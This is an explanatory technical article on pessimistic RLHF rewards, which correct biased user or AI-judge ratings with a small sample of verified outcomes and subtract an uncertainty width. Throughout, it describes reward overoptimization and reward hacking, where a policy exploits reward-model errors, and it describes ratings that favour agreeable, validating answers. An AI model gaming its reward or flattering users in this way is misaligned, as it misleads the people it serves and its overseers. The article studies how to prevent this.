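# Pessimistic training rewards built from the uncertainty of a small gold sample

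## Cheap biased ratings and a small gold sample of verified outcomes

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to imitate text, including example answers written by people. In the second stage, called reinforcement learning, the model answers questions, and developers give each answer a score, called a reward, and adjust the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. This stage needs far more scores than anyone can check. Most of them come from quick judgements by people or another AI system, which can err in the same direction every time.

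A pessimistic training reward is a proposed remedy for biased quick judgements when a small number of answers also have verified outcomes. Developers use the verified outcomes to correct the quick judgements. They then lower each answer's reward by more when the correction is more uncertain, as it is when the verified outcomes carry little information about that answer.

### An assistant that gives advice

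Suppose a company runs an assistant that advises people on health, careers and money. A user asks whether to take a job in another city and rates the answer right after reading it. The company collects millions of these ratings. It also picks a few hundred conversations and contacts the users some months later to find out whether the advice worked.

The rating at the end of the conversation is a *proxy label*, a cheap rating that may be systematically wrong. The result of the follow-up is a *gold label*, a verified outcome for one answer. The company treats gold labels as the truth, but they cost money and take months to obtain. The few hundred answers with gold labels make up the *gold sample*.

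Collecting more ratings can average out raters' random mistakes, but not their systematic ones. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for language models optimised for users' well-being, argues that single-session ratings favour answers that agree with users and validate their view of the situation, even when disagreement would serve them better. AI judges, which many developers now use in place of human raters, are also biased. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists preferences for longer answers, for answers from models similar to the judge and for whichever answer comes first.

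Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained two versions of a shopping assistant to measure how much immediate ratings can differ from outcomes. One version learned from ratings that a simulated customer gave at the end of the conversation, and the other from ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing how the purchase turned out. The researchers then recruited 200 people, who each used one version, rated it, learned whether the product met their requirements and rated the assistant again. The version trained on immediate ratings scored 3.74 out of 5 before people knew the outcome and 2.65 afterwards, with a regret rate of 64%. The other version scored 3.69 and then 3.71, with a regret rate of 23%. The immediate ratings alone would not have shown which assistant served its users better. However, participants learned the outcome within the same session, and it was easy to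 check, such as whether a television had the required resolution. It is much harder to establish whether someone should have moved to another city.

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, came closer to the advice case. In it, 2,302 UK residents talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most of them about health, careers or relationships and a control group about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice. Participants who followed it rated its benefit about one point higher, on a five-point scale, than participants who did not. The gap was just as large in the control group, and personal advice produced no lasting gain in well-being over a chat about hobbies. Asking people only whether the advice helped could therefore record successes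 that the advice did not cause. A pessimistic reward does not protect against this mistake, because the method takes the gold labels as true.

### Policy, reward model and reference policy

The *policy* is the model being trained. For each prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible answer y. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the same model before this training. A *reward model* is a second model that developers fit to labelled answers so that it can predict scores for unrated ones.

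Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference policy. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy rarely gives. In the standard formulation, which Xia and colleagues also use, training maximises

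average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference policy),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that achieves the maximum has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where r(x, y) is the reward. The exponential makes errors in the reward expensive. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the reward model overrates one answer by 0.2. That answer becomes e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to the alternatives as it would be with an accurate reward. The KL penalty limits movement away from the reference policy, but it applies equally to answers that deserve their reward and answers that do not.

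### Overoptimization

As training goes on, the measured reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers can level off and then fall, which is called *overoptimization*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised against a small model and tracked the large model's score.

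One of their methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score from the small model. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the large model's score followed the curve

R(d) = d (a − b d),

where a and b are constants that depend on, among other things, the size of the small model. The score peaks at d = a / 2b and is back where it started at d = a / b. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a different shape, d (a − b log d), with the same rise and fall. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early: it did not raise the large model's score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their training settings.

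Papers on such experiments call the large model a "gold reward model", a term that is easy to confuse with gold labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe it as a replacement for human feedback. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that it is much larger than the models that learn from it in order to mimic human preferences, which are too complex for a network of finite size to capture. Its scores are not verified outcomes. It can also score every answer cheaply, which the advice company cannot do.

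The source of the error also differs. In these experiments the large model's scores are correct by definition, and the small model errs because it was trained on too few comparisons or lacks capacity. More comparisons therefore help, though slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, D), where M is the number of comparisons and D is the KL divergence that the developer allows. By that formula, the developer should raise D only about as fast as log M grows.

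The assistant's proxy labels are a worse case, since another million ratings would repeat the same error. Gold labels can reveal the error, but a few hundred of them are probably too few to train on alone. Gao and colleagues found that their reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Today's models may need fewer, but a few hundred outcomes spread over health, careers and money is still a small sample. The idea is therefore to keep the proxy labels and use the gold sample to correct them.

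### Why a good measurement can make a bad reward

Suppose the company only wants to know how good last month's answers were. It averages the proxy labels of all the answers and uses the gold sample to estimate the *correction*, which is the average of gold label minus proxy label. Adding the correction to the average proxy label removes the raters' bias if the company drew the gold sample at random from those answers.

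The same correction can fail when the corrected ratings are used as training rewards. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, and raters overstate the value of plain answers by 0.1 and of reassuring answers by 0.6. If 80% of last month's answers were plain and the rest were reassuring, the average overstatement is 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from every rating corrects the monthly average but leaves each reassuring answer overrated by 0.4 and each plain answer underrated by 0.1. Training on these rewards makes reassuring answers more common. Once they make up 90% of the output, the average overstatement is 0.55, so after the same correction the company still overestimates its assistant's average rating by 0.35.

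Xia and colleagues handle a change of this kind by reweighting. They weight each labelled answer by the probability that the current source of answers would produce it, divided by the probability that the source of the labelled sample would. Their accurate labels are human preferences, not verified outcomes, but the same arithmetic applies. The company could also estimate one correction for plain answers and another for reassuring ones. Both methods require reassuring answers in the gold sample. A sample of 300 would contain about 60. A rarer kind of answer might appear only two or three times, which would make the estimated correction very noisy.

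Noise does damage even when it has no bias. Training raises the probability of answers with a high estimated reward, and a disproportionate number of those have estimates that happen to be too high. Gao and colleagues work through a simple case in which the measured reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both with a normal distribution. For each point of measured reward, the expected true reward then rises by

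Var(true reward) / (Var(true reward) + Var(noise)).

When the variances are equal, half of any apparent gain is illusory. True quality would still rise, but more slowly than measured quality, so the declines that Gao and colleagues observed must have another cause.

### Support and the shift away from it

Ackermann and colleagues attribute this to *distribution shift*. Developers fit the reward model to labelled answers from the reference policy. As training proceeds, the policy's answers become less like these, and the reward model scores them less accurately. If the reward model cannot represent human judgement exactly, training may miss the best policy even with unlimited labels, because all the labels are for the reference policy's answers.

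The *support* of the gold sample is the set of answers that had a positive chance of entering it. An answer outside that set is *off support*. Ackermann and colleagues note that a language model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, so no answer is formally off support if the company samples answers at random. But an answer with a probability of one in a billion will almost certainly be missing from 300 follow-ups, which leaves the gold sample with no direct evidence about it.

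The way outcomes reach the company can also exclude some answers entirely. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's answer immediately and again after a related event. Eight people used it for two weeks. Of 182 conversations, 71 received both ratings, on average 44 hours apart, and when trust ratings changed, they mostly fell. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence. The extension asked for a second rating only if the conversation fell under one of nine topics and the user later received an email in Gmail on the same topic with enough words in common. Advice that led to no email, such as advice to leave things as they are, could not receive a second rating.

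Delay widens the gap because a gold label that takes six months to arrive applies to an answer the assistant gave six months ago, and the company may have retrained the assistant several times since.

### The proposal and two doubts about it

The proposed method corrects each proxy label using the gold sample, subtracts an allowance for the uncertainty of that correction, and trains the policy on the resulting lower bound instead of the best estimate.

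The pessimistic reward draws on offline reinforcement learning and on uncertainty penalties in training from human feedback. In offline reinforcement learning, systems learn from a fixed dataset and cannot try an action to see what happens, and researchers often judge a policy by a deliberately low estimate of its value. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applies this pessimism to language models. To penalize uncertainty, a developer can, for example, train several reward models and lower the reward of answers on which they disagree. Aouad and colleagues count both pessimistic adjustments and such ensembles among the methods that can mitigate overoptimization. The labels in this work are mostly preferences, so its results may not carry over to a reward that developers correct with verified outcomes.

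The gold sample can justify a lower bound for answers like those it contains, but training may move the policy to answers that had no realistic chance of being sampled. It is unclear whether the bound holds for those answers as often as its stated confidence level implies.

The other doubt is how much good advice a pessimistic reward would stop the assistant from giving. Xu and colleagues warn that too little pessimism permits reward hacking, in which the policy gains reward through errors in the reward model, while too much leads to underestimates of good policies, which training then excludes. They regard the KL divergence as a rough indicator of uncertainty that can be too high or too low. In the advice case, the loss would fall on unusual answers, which have the fewest gold labels. Some of those answers are bad and deserve a low reward, but others may be exactly what a particular user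 needs to hear, and Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice that surprised them. A penalty for uncertainty lowers the reward for both the good and the bad answers.

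## How the penalised reward is computed

The developer computes the penalised reward by subtracting the *width*, an allowance for uncertainty, from the *corrected reward*, which is the proxy label plus the estimated correction. The correction comes from statistics, where people use it to measure averages cheaply.

### Correcting an average

The company's corrected monthly average is the mean proxy label plus the mean correction. This is the simplest form of *prediction-powered inference*, which combines a small labelled sample with predictions for many more cases. The mean proxy label is precise because it covers millions of answers, but it is biased. The correction is less precise because it is estimated from only a few hundred follow-ups.

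Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this method to compare machine translation systems. They give a version with an adjustable weight λ on the proxy labels:

λ × (average proxy label over answers without gold labels) + (average over the gold sample of gold label − λ × proxy label).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the ratings, and setting it to 1 gives the simple form. The estimate is right on average for any λ fixed in advance, however biased the ratings are, as long as the answers with and without gold labels come from the same source.

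A single estimate can still differ from the true value because of which answers happened to enter the gold sample. The standard error measures the typical size of this error. When ratings are plentiful and λ is 1, it is the standard deviation of the gold-minus-proxy differences divided by the square root of the number of gold labels. Subtracting k standard errors from the estimate gives a lower confidence bound. If the estimate follows a normal distribution, k = 1.645 gives a bound that lies below the true value in 95% of repeated samples, a percentage called the bound's *coverage*.

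The guarantee covers only the average over the answers the company drew its gold sample from. It does not extend to training rewards, as the example of plain and reassuring answers showed.

### Correcting the training labels

Xia and colleagues build the correction into training. They start from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. If a judge prefers answer y₁ to answer y₂, the loss for that pair is

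−log σ( β [ log π(y₁ | x)/π_ref(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x)/π_ref(y₂ | x) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. When an AI judge prefers the wrong answer, training pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

Some pairs also have a human label. For each of these, the method computes the loss twice, once with the AI label and once with the human label, and uses the difference to correct the total:

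debiased loss = (average loss with AI labels) − (weighted average, over the human-labelled pairs, of loss with the AI label minus loss with the human label).

This is the prediction-powered estimator with a loss in place of an outcome. Each weight is the product of the probability ratios, introduced earlier, for the two answers in a pair. Here the ratios are between the model that wrote the AI-labelled pairs and the one that wrote the human-labelled pairs. The weights matter only when the two models differ. The theory requires that the models overlap, so that no relevant answer has a vanishing probability.

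In their main tests, Xia and colleagues took pairs with accurate labels, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a biased judge, and restored the accurate label on a random 20% of the pairs. A further test used a small language model as the judge and a larger one in place of people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each trained model won when it generated text with little randomness.

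| Task | DPO on mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO on accurate labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, small model as judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

Debiasing closed between 77% and 92% of the gap to accurate labels in the first three rows and 60% in the last. The last row is closer to the company's problem, because a weak judge probably errs more on some kinds of answer than on others, whereas random flips affect all kinds equally. Even in that row, the same model had written all the pairs, so the weights had nothing to correct.

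A second method from Xia and colleagues does depend on the weights. It generates new answers during training, recomputes the weights as the policy changes and clips extreme values. On the same three tasks, it closed only 29% to 46% of the gap. The two results are not directly comparable because the second method optimises a different objective and the researchers trained it for only one pass. Still, the smaller gains suggest that correction is harder when the policy changes.

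Neither method penalises the policy for uncertainty. Both in effect leave the judge's verdict unchanged for an answer unlike any in the human-labelled pairs, and they treat a correction based on a handful of pairs as exact.

### An example with four kinds of answer

Suppose the assistant gives four kinds of advice, A, B, C and D. It started giving D advice only after the company drew its gold sample, so D has many ratings but no gold labels. Ratings and outcomes both range from 0 to 1, and within each kind the gold-minus-proxy differences have a standard deviation of 0.36. A, B and C have 144, 36 and 9 gold labels, so dividing 0.36 by √144, √36 and √9 gives the standard errors of their corrections.

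| Kind | Mean rating | Gold labels | Mean correction | Standard error | Rating after one pooled correction | Rating after separate correction | Lower bound, k = 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 144 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.70 | 36 | −0.10 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.80 | 9 | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.90 | 0 | unknown | none | 0.84 | unknown | 0 |

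The average difference over all 189 gold labels is −0.06. If the company applies this pooled correction to every rating, all four kinds of advice drop by the same amount and the raters' ranking stays the same. D still comes out best, at 0.84, although nobody has checked whether that kind of advice works.

The alternative is to correct each kind separately and subtract its width. The company also needs a *floor*, the lowest value a reward can take, which is 0 here. The *lower-bound reward* is then

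max( proxy label + correction − k × standard error, floor ).

C now ranks first with 0.55, and A and B are tied at 0.50. D has no gold labels, so no finite width can cover its uncertainty, and its reward is set to the floor. C's lead is narrow, and A would overtake it if k were above about 2.2.

With β at 0.1, training on the pooled correction would make D about 20 times as likely relative to A as it was under the reference policy. Training on the lower-bound reward would make D less than a hundredth as likely relative to A as it was under that policy, and C about 1.7 times as likely.

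Reweighting alone would not have achieved this. Suppose a retrained assistant gives 80% of its advice in kind C and 10% each in A and B. To estimate this assistant's average correction, the company would give each of its nine C labels about 17 times the weight of a label drawn in proportion to the new mix. The standard error would rise from 0.03 for the original mix to about 0.10, and almost all of it would come from those nine labels. If the assistant shifted its advice to kind D instead, the company would have no labels to reweight.

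k should also be larger when there are only nine labels. The value 1.645 assumes that the standard deviation of the differences is known, but the company has to estimate it from the labels. Student's t distribution allows for this and gives k = 1.86 for nine labels, which lowers C's bound to 0.53. The bounds for A and B barely change. If the company had good reason to think that the differences vary by the same amount in every kind, it could estimate one standard deviation from all 189 labels, and k would return to about 1.65.

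Using the t distribution assumes that the differences are roughly normal, which is doubtful if each outcome records only whether the advice worked. Gao, Sicilia and Shi warn that the normal approximation can break down with small samples and scores that take few values. They offer a permutation test that avoids this approximation but requires the differences to be distributed symmetrically.

The bounds apply only to the average answer of each kind. An answer of kind C with a rating of 1 would earn 1 − 0.05 − 0.20 = 0.75, but the calculation gives no 95% assurance that this answer is worth at least 0.75. Within each kind, training still favours the answers with the highest ratings, which may be the ones that raters overrate most.

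### Borrowing evidence from other kinds

Using the 144 labels for A to help correct C could introduce bias. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, study this problem for sets of related measurements with only 20 to 40 labels each. They point out that a shared correction is biased if the errors differ even mildly between the measurements, as they do between A and B.

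Applying the pooled correction first and a separate one afterwards doesn't help either, because the pooled correction cancels out. For C, the pooled correction lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.74. The average remaining difference across the nine labels is then +0.01, which brings the estimate back to 0.75 with the same standard error as before.

Emmenegger and colleagues instead borrow the shape of the relationship between proxy and gold labels. In the example, the labels for A and B might show that outcomes improve with ratings up to 0.7 and hardly at all beyond that. The company could rescale the ratings of C to match and use the nine C labels to correct the remaining error. The estimate for C still depends on C's own labels, so a wrong guess about the shape would widen the bound without biasing it. If the relationship is a straight line, rescaling has no advantage over a well-chosen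 λ.

To test coverage, they used scores from one language model as the truth and scores from another as the proxy. With very few labels, coverage was worse when they chose λ from the same labels they used for the correction, and it improved when they fixed λ at 1. They then collected 14,400 human judgements for 72 comparisons, with 40 labelled items in each. Borrowing the shape gave narrower intervals, but without a complete set of human labels they could not check how often those intervals contained the true value. The method does not help with D, because it needs some labels of the kind in question.

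### From kinds to features

Since real advice does not fall into four kinds, a developer can instead describe each answer by a list of d numbers, its feature vector φ, which might record the topic, the length and whether the advice is hard to reverse. A gold label for one answer is then also evidence about answers with similar features, even if they don't belong to the same kind.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) derive a lower bound for this setting in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They had a small dataset with rewards and a large one without. Neither dataset had ratings, so they predicted the reward itself from the features. The company could fit the gold-minus-proxy difference in the same way and add the result to the rating.

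The method assumes that the expected reward is an exact linear function of the features, φᵀθ, with unknown coefficients θ. It estimates θ by ridge regression, which is ordinary least squares with a small penalty, of strength ν, on large coefficients. It then forms the matrix

Λ = νI + Σ φφᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over the labelled examples. The reward for an answer with features φ is

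max( φᵀθ̂ − c √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), 0 ),

where θ̂ is the estimate of θ and c is a multiplier. The square root is small for combinations of features that occur often in the labelled data and large for combinations that are rare there. The coefficients that remain plausible given the data form an ellipsoid, which is longest in the directions with the fewest labels, and for this reason the width is called elliptical.

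The four kinds are a special case, with one feature for each kind that equals 1 for its answers and 0 for all others. With ν = 1, the square root becomes 1/√(n + 1) for a kind with n labels. That is 0.08 for A, 0.16 for B, 0.32 for C and 1 for D, nearly the same pattern as the standard errors. The multiplier, however, is much larger than before:

c = √ν + r_max √( 2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + N/(νd)) ).

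Here N is the number of labels, r_max is the largest possible reward and δ is the chance of failure that the developer accepts. With 189 labels, four features, r_max = 1 and δ = 5%, c is about 5.6, compared with 1.645 × 0.36, or about 0.6, in the earlier calculation. The lower-bound reward for A drops to 0.08, and the rewards for all the other kinds fall to the floor.

Part of the difference arises because the bound from Hu and colleagues gives a stronger guarantee. It is *simultaneous*, meaning that with 95% probability it holds for every possible answer at once. The bounds in the table are *pointwise*, meaning that each has 95% coverage for a single kind. If the three errors are independent, at least one of the three bounds will be false in about 14% of samples. The formula from Hu and colleagues also allows for the worst noise that the reward range permits, while the table uses the spread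 that the company measured.

A linear function may describe advice poorly. Lai, Chang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the linear assumption rigid and rarely met in practice. They instead use a kernel, a function that measures how similar two examples are, so the predicted reward can be nonlinear. Their method still subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from the fitted reward.

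### An ensemble in place of the formula

Neural networks have no matrix Λ that summarises what they have learned. For these, Hu and colleagues train several reward models on the same labelled data and measure how much they disagree. If μ is the average prediction for an example and s is the standard deviation of the predictions, the reward is

max( μ − k s, 0 ).

They also consider taking the lowest prediction in the ensemble. With ten models and normally distributed predictions, this is on average about 1.6 standard deviations below the mean. In their experiments, they subtracted k s from the lowest of ten predictions and raised k when the unlabelled data appeared to have lower rewards than the labelled data. This rule for choosing k would work badly for the company, because new answers tend to have higher predicted rewards than old ones during training, so the rule would set k to zero.

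The standard deviation s measures how much ten models differ after training on the same examples, so it also can't be interpreted as a standard error. The value μ − 1.645 s is not guaranteed to lie below the truth 95% of the time, because models that share an error can agree closely and still be wrong.

Hu and colleagues tested the ensemble reward on simulated robots, using 50 recorded runs labelled with rewards and a larger set without labels. On a one-legged hopping robot, with labelled runs from random movement and unlabelled runs from an expert, training with the penalised reward gave a score of 92, compared with 85 without the penalty and 4 when every unlabelled example was given a reward of zero. When the labelled runs came from the expert and the unlabelled runs from random movement, the scores were 43 with the penalty, 28 without it and 53 with zeros. The penalty was therefore a reasonable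 compromise, although neither of its gains over the unpenalised reward was large compared with the variation between training runs.

A policy trained on the true rewards scored only 40 in the first case and 18 in the second. The penalised reward cannot have been more accurate than the true rewards, so some of its advantage must have come from how it interacted with the training algorithm.

### A predictor trained on the gold sample

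Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) wrote *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* with a medical application in mind. A brain implant for Parkinson's disease records a patient's neural signals every second, but the reward, a score for slowness of movement, arrives only every two minutes. The unlabelled data again have no ratings, so the researchers make their own proxy from the few labels they have. Their procedure has four steps.

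1. Fit a flexible model, such as a random forest, to the labelled data. This auxiliary model predicts the reward of any example.
2. On the labelled data, regress the true reward minus the auxiliary prediction on the features. Call the coefficients θ_L.
3. On the unlabelled data, regress the auxiliary prediction on the same features. Call the coefficients θ_U.
4. Add the two sets of coefficients to predict the reward, and subtract a multiple of the standard error.

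For n labelled and N unlabelled examples, the standard error of the prediction at features φ is

√( φᵀΣ_Lφ / n + φᵀΣ_Uφ / N ),

where Σ_L and Σ_U measure the variability of the two sets of coefficients. The procedure computes both from the residuals that the regressions actually leave, so it does not have to assume that the noise is equally large everywhere. When N is much larger than n, the second term almost vanishes.

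If the features record only the kind of answer, the regressions reduce to averages. The prediction for kind C is then the average auxiliary prediction over all C answers, plus the average of the gold label minus the auxiliary prediction over the nine labelled C answers. The four-kinds table uses the same calculation, but with the user's rating instead of the auxiliary model's prediction.

Zhu and colleagues use a two-sided interval's multiplier, which is 1.96 at the 95% level and slightly more cautious than 1.645. They use pointwise bounds and do not impose a floor.

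The procedure uses the same labelled data to fit the auxiliary model and to measure its errors, which would matter a great deal with a few hundred labels. A random forest fits its own training examples better than new ones, so the residuals are too small and the width is too narrow. Emmenegger and colleagues avoid this in one of their methods by dividing the labels into parts and predicting each part with a model fitted to the others. Ratings from users do not have this problem, because the raters never saw the gold labels.

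Zhu and colleagues tested their method on data they simulated from one patient's recordings, with 160 labelled and 19,200 unlabelled observations. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better. Their method averaged −1,124, Hu and colleagues' method −1,142 and a prediction without a penalty −1,166. The differences are many times their standard errors. However, Hu and colleagues' method also penalises the estimated long-run value of each action, and Zhu and colleagues attribute its lower score in this test to that second penalty. The result therefore does not isolate the benefit of narrower widths.

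### When unlabelled answers narrow the width

Hu and colleagues state that unlabelled data cannot reduce uncertainty about the reward. In their method, such data only help predict how one situation leads to the next, which is no use to an assistant that gives a single answer. Zhu and colleagues do get smaller widths from unlabelled data, but the two claims are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the features.

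A gold label consists of the linear model's prediction, misfit, and luck. Misfit is the systematic part that the linear model misses. It depends on the answer, so a better model could predict it. Luck is whatever the recorded data cannot predict, such as whether the new employer goes bankrupt.

Hu and colleagues assume no misfit, so the only unknowns are the linear coefficients, and an answer without a gold label contains no information about them. Zhu and colleagues allow for misfit, which an ordinary regression treats as additional noise. If the auxiliary model predicts the misfit, the regression on the many unlabelled examples can average it out, so the regression on the few labelled examples doesn't have to.

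Suppose one kind of answer has 100 gold labels with a variance of 0.25, of which 0.09 comes from misfit and 0.16 from luck. Using the gold labels alone, the standard error of the average is √(0.25/100), or 0.05. Adding a perfect auxiliary model and unlimited unlabelled answers reduces it to √(0.16/100), or 0.04. If all the variance came from luck, the standard error would stay at 0.05 whichever model was used.

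Zhu and colleagues' paper formally requires the auxiliary model's errors to be small relative to the errors that the linear model leaves, so if the linear model leaves none, no auxiliary model qualifies. The widths shrink only when the linear model leaves some error, but the bound is valid for individual answers only if the linear model is a reasonable approximation. The narrower width is fully justified for an average over many answers, but less so for any single answer that the linear model describes badly.

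A user's rating can do more than an auxiliary model because it can contain information missing from the conversation. For example, a user may know that the job in the other city is with an old friend but never mention it. A rating that reflects this knowledge reduces the part that would otherwise count as luck. This does not contradict Hu and colleagues, whose unlabelled data had no ratings.

Whether ratings narrow the width depends on how closely they track outcomes. At λ = 1, the relevant variance is

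Var(gold) + Var(proxy) − 2 Cov(gold, proxy),

which is smaller than the variance of the gold labels alone only if the covariance exceeds half the variance of the proxy labels. Suppose the gold labels have a standard deviation of 0.5 and the ratings 0.3. With a correlation of 0.7, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.36, as in the four-kinds example, and the 144 labels for A are worth about 277 without ratings. With a correlation of 0.3 the ratings bring no benefit. With no correlation they raise the standard deviation to 0.58, so the company would get a narrower width by ignoring them.

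The best choice of λ removes that risk, at least when the sample is large enough to estimate λ well. Gao, Sicilia and Shi show that the share of gold labels saved is then about the square of the correlation, or 49% for a correlation of 0.7. The formula does not depend on bias, so raters who overstate every answer by the same amount do no harm. Even a negative correlation helps, because λ can be negative.

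When the kinds are corrected separately, the correlation has to hold within each one. If raters correctly prefer C to A but cannot tell good C advice from bad, their ratings would correlate positively over all answers, but the width for C would be as large as before, or larger. An auxiliary model and the users' ratings would each supply a prediction for D, but the company could not correct either one without a gold label for D.

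## Why penalising uncertainty limits the loss

Training on the lower-bound reward makes D advice rare, even though it may be the best the assistant could give. The main argument for accepting that risk is an inequality that limits how far the trained policy can fall short of the best one. The limit depends only on the widths, regardless of how the developer computed them.

### The inequality for a single answer

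Let r be an answer's true reward, r̂ its corrected reward and w its width. Let V(π) be the average true reward of policy π's answers. The best policy, π*, maximises V, and the pessimistic policy, π̂, maximises the average of r̂ − w. The argument assumes that r lies within w of r̂ for every answer that either policy gives, and it has three steps.

1. V(π̂) is at least the average of r̂ − w over the answers of π̂, because no true reward is below its lower bound.
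2. That average is at least the average of r̂ − w over the answers of π*, because π̂ has the highest such average of all policies.
3. This second average is at least the average of r − 2w over the answers of π*, because r̂ is at least r − w.

The last quantity equals V(π*) minus twice the average width, so

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2 × (average width over the answers of π*).

The left-hand side is the pessimistic policy's shortfall, which many papers call regret or suboptimality. Answers that the best policy never gives do not appear on the right-hand side, so their widths can be arbitrarily large without affecting the bound. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) derive the inequality in a footnote of *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and believe it was already folklore.

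Raising negative lower bounds to 0 doesn't affect the argument, because true rewards are never below 0 and the bounds therefore stay valid. The argument also holds with a KL penalty if the developer subtracts the penalty from both policies' values and defines π* as the best policy after the penalty.

In the four-kinds example, the widths are 0.05 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.20 for C. Suppose the company ignores the KL penalty and always gives C advice, which has the highest lower bound. If the bounds hold, the shortfall is at most 0.10 if A is the best kind and at most 0.20 if B is. If D is the best, the shortfall could reach 0.45, because D could be worth up to 1. Whichever kind is best, the first step guarantees that the new policy is worth at least 0.55.

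### Training without the penalty

Now let π_g be the policy with the highest average corrected reward, with nothing subtracted. The same reasoning gives

V(π*) − V(π_g) ≤ (average width over the answers of π*) + (average width over the answers of π_g).

One of the two widths now comes from the trained policy's answers. If every answer had the same width, the two guarantees would be equal, and subtracting the width would not change the ranking of answers. The guarantees differ when some widths are much larger than others, because training without a penalty can lead the policy to answers with large widths.

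Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why it tends to do so. For a single answer, their decomposition splits the shortfall of π_g into three parts:

- the average of r̂ − r over the answers of π_g
- the average of r − r̂ over the answers of π*
- the average of r̂ over the answers of π*, minus its average over the answers of π_g.

The third part is never positive, because π_g maximises r̂. If the corrected reward is unbiased, the second part averages to zero over repeated samples, because π* does not depend on the data. The first part would also average to zero if the developer had chosen π_g without using the data. But the developer chose it for its high corrected rewards, and some of those are high only by chance. Jin and colleagues call this dependence between the policy and the errors spurious correlation. With valid lower bounds in place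 of r̂, the first part cannot be positive.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how much damage the errors can do. In a version adapted to the company, 280 of its 300 gold labels are for a standard kind of advice that is always worth 0.5. The other 20 labels are each for a different kind of advice that succeeds a quarter of the time, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one of these 20 labels is a success. If one is, the company would estimate that kind's value at 1 and switch to it, although it is really worth 0.25.

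Rashidinejad and colleagues use a width of

√( log(2m/δ) / (2n) ),

where m is the number of kinds, n is the number of labels for the kind in question and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With δ = 5%, the width is 1.83 for a kind with one label and 0.11 for the standard kind. The standard kind's lower bound is 0.39 and the others' are all below zero, so the company keeps its standard advice. A larger sample would not remove the need for a penalty, because it may include kinds that are rarer still. For every sample size from 500 upwards, the researchers prove that there is a problem in which the best option supplies more than 90% of the data and the unpenalised choice still falls short by almost 0.3 on average.

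### What the guarantee requires

The lower bounds must hold for the answers that the trained policy gives. The developer uses the same data to compute the bounds and to choose the policy, so an answer is more likely to be chosen if its lower bound is wrongly high. Jin and colleagues therefore require simultaneous bounds, which hold for all answers at once. The requirement on the upper bounds is weaker, because the third step uses them only for the answers of π*, which do not depend on the data.

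If the company wants the lower bounds for A, B and C to hold together with 95% probability, it can allow each bound a third of the 5% chance of error. This raises k from 1.645 to 2.13 and leaves C only just ahead of A, at 0.495 to 0.486. With 20 kinds of answer, k would be 2.81. A language model can give far more than 20 kinds, and many will have no gold labels from which to compute a width.

The guarantee is also only informative if the best policy mostly stays on support. Off support, the width has to be as large as the range of rewards, so the inequality is still true but rules nothing out. However, the three steps never use the fact that π* is the best policy, so any other policy π can take its place:

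V(π̂) ≥ V(π) − 2 × (average width over the answers of π).

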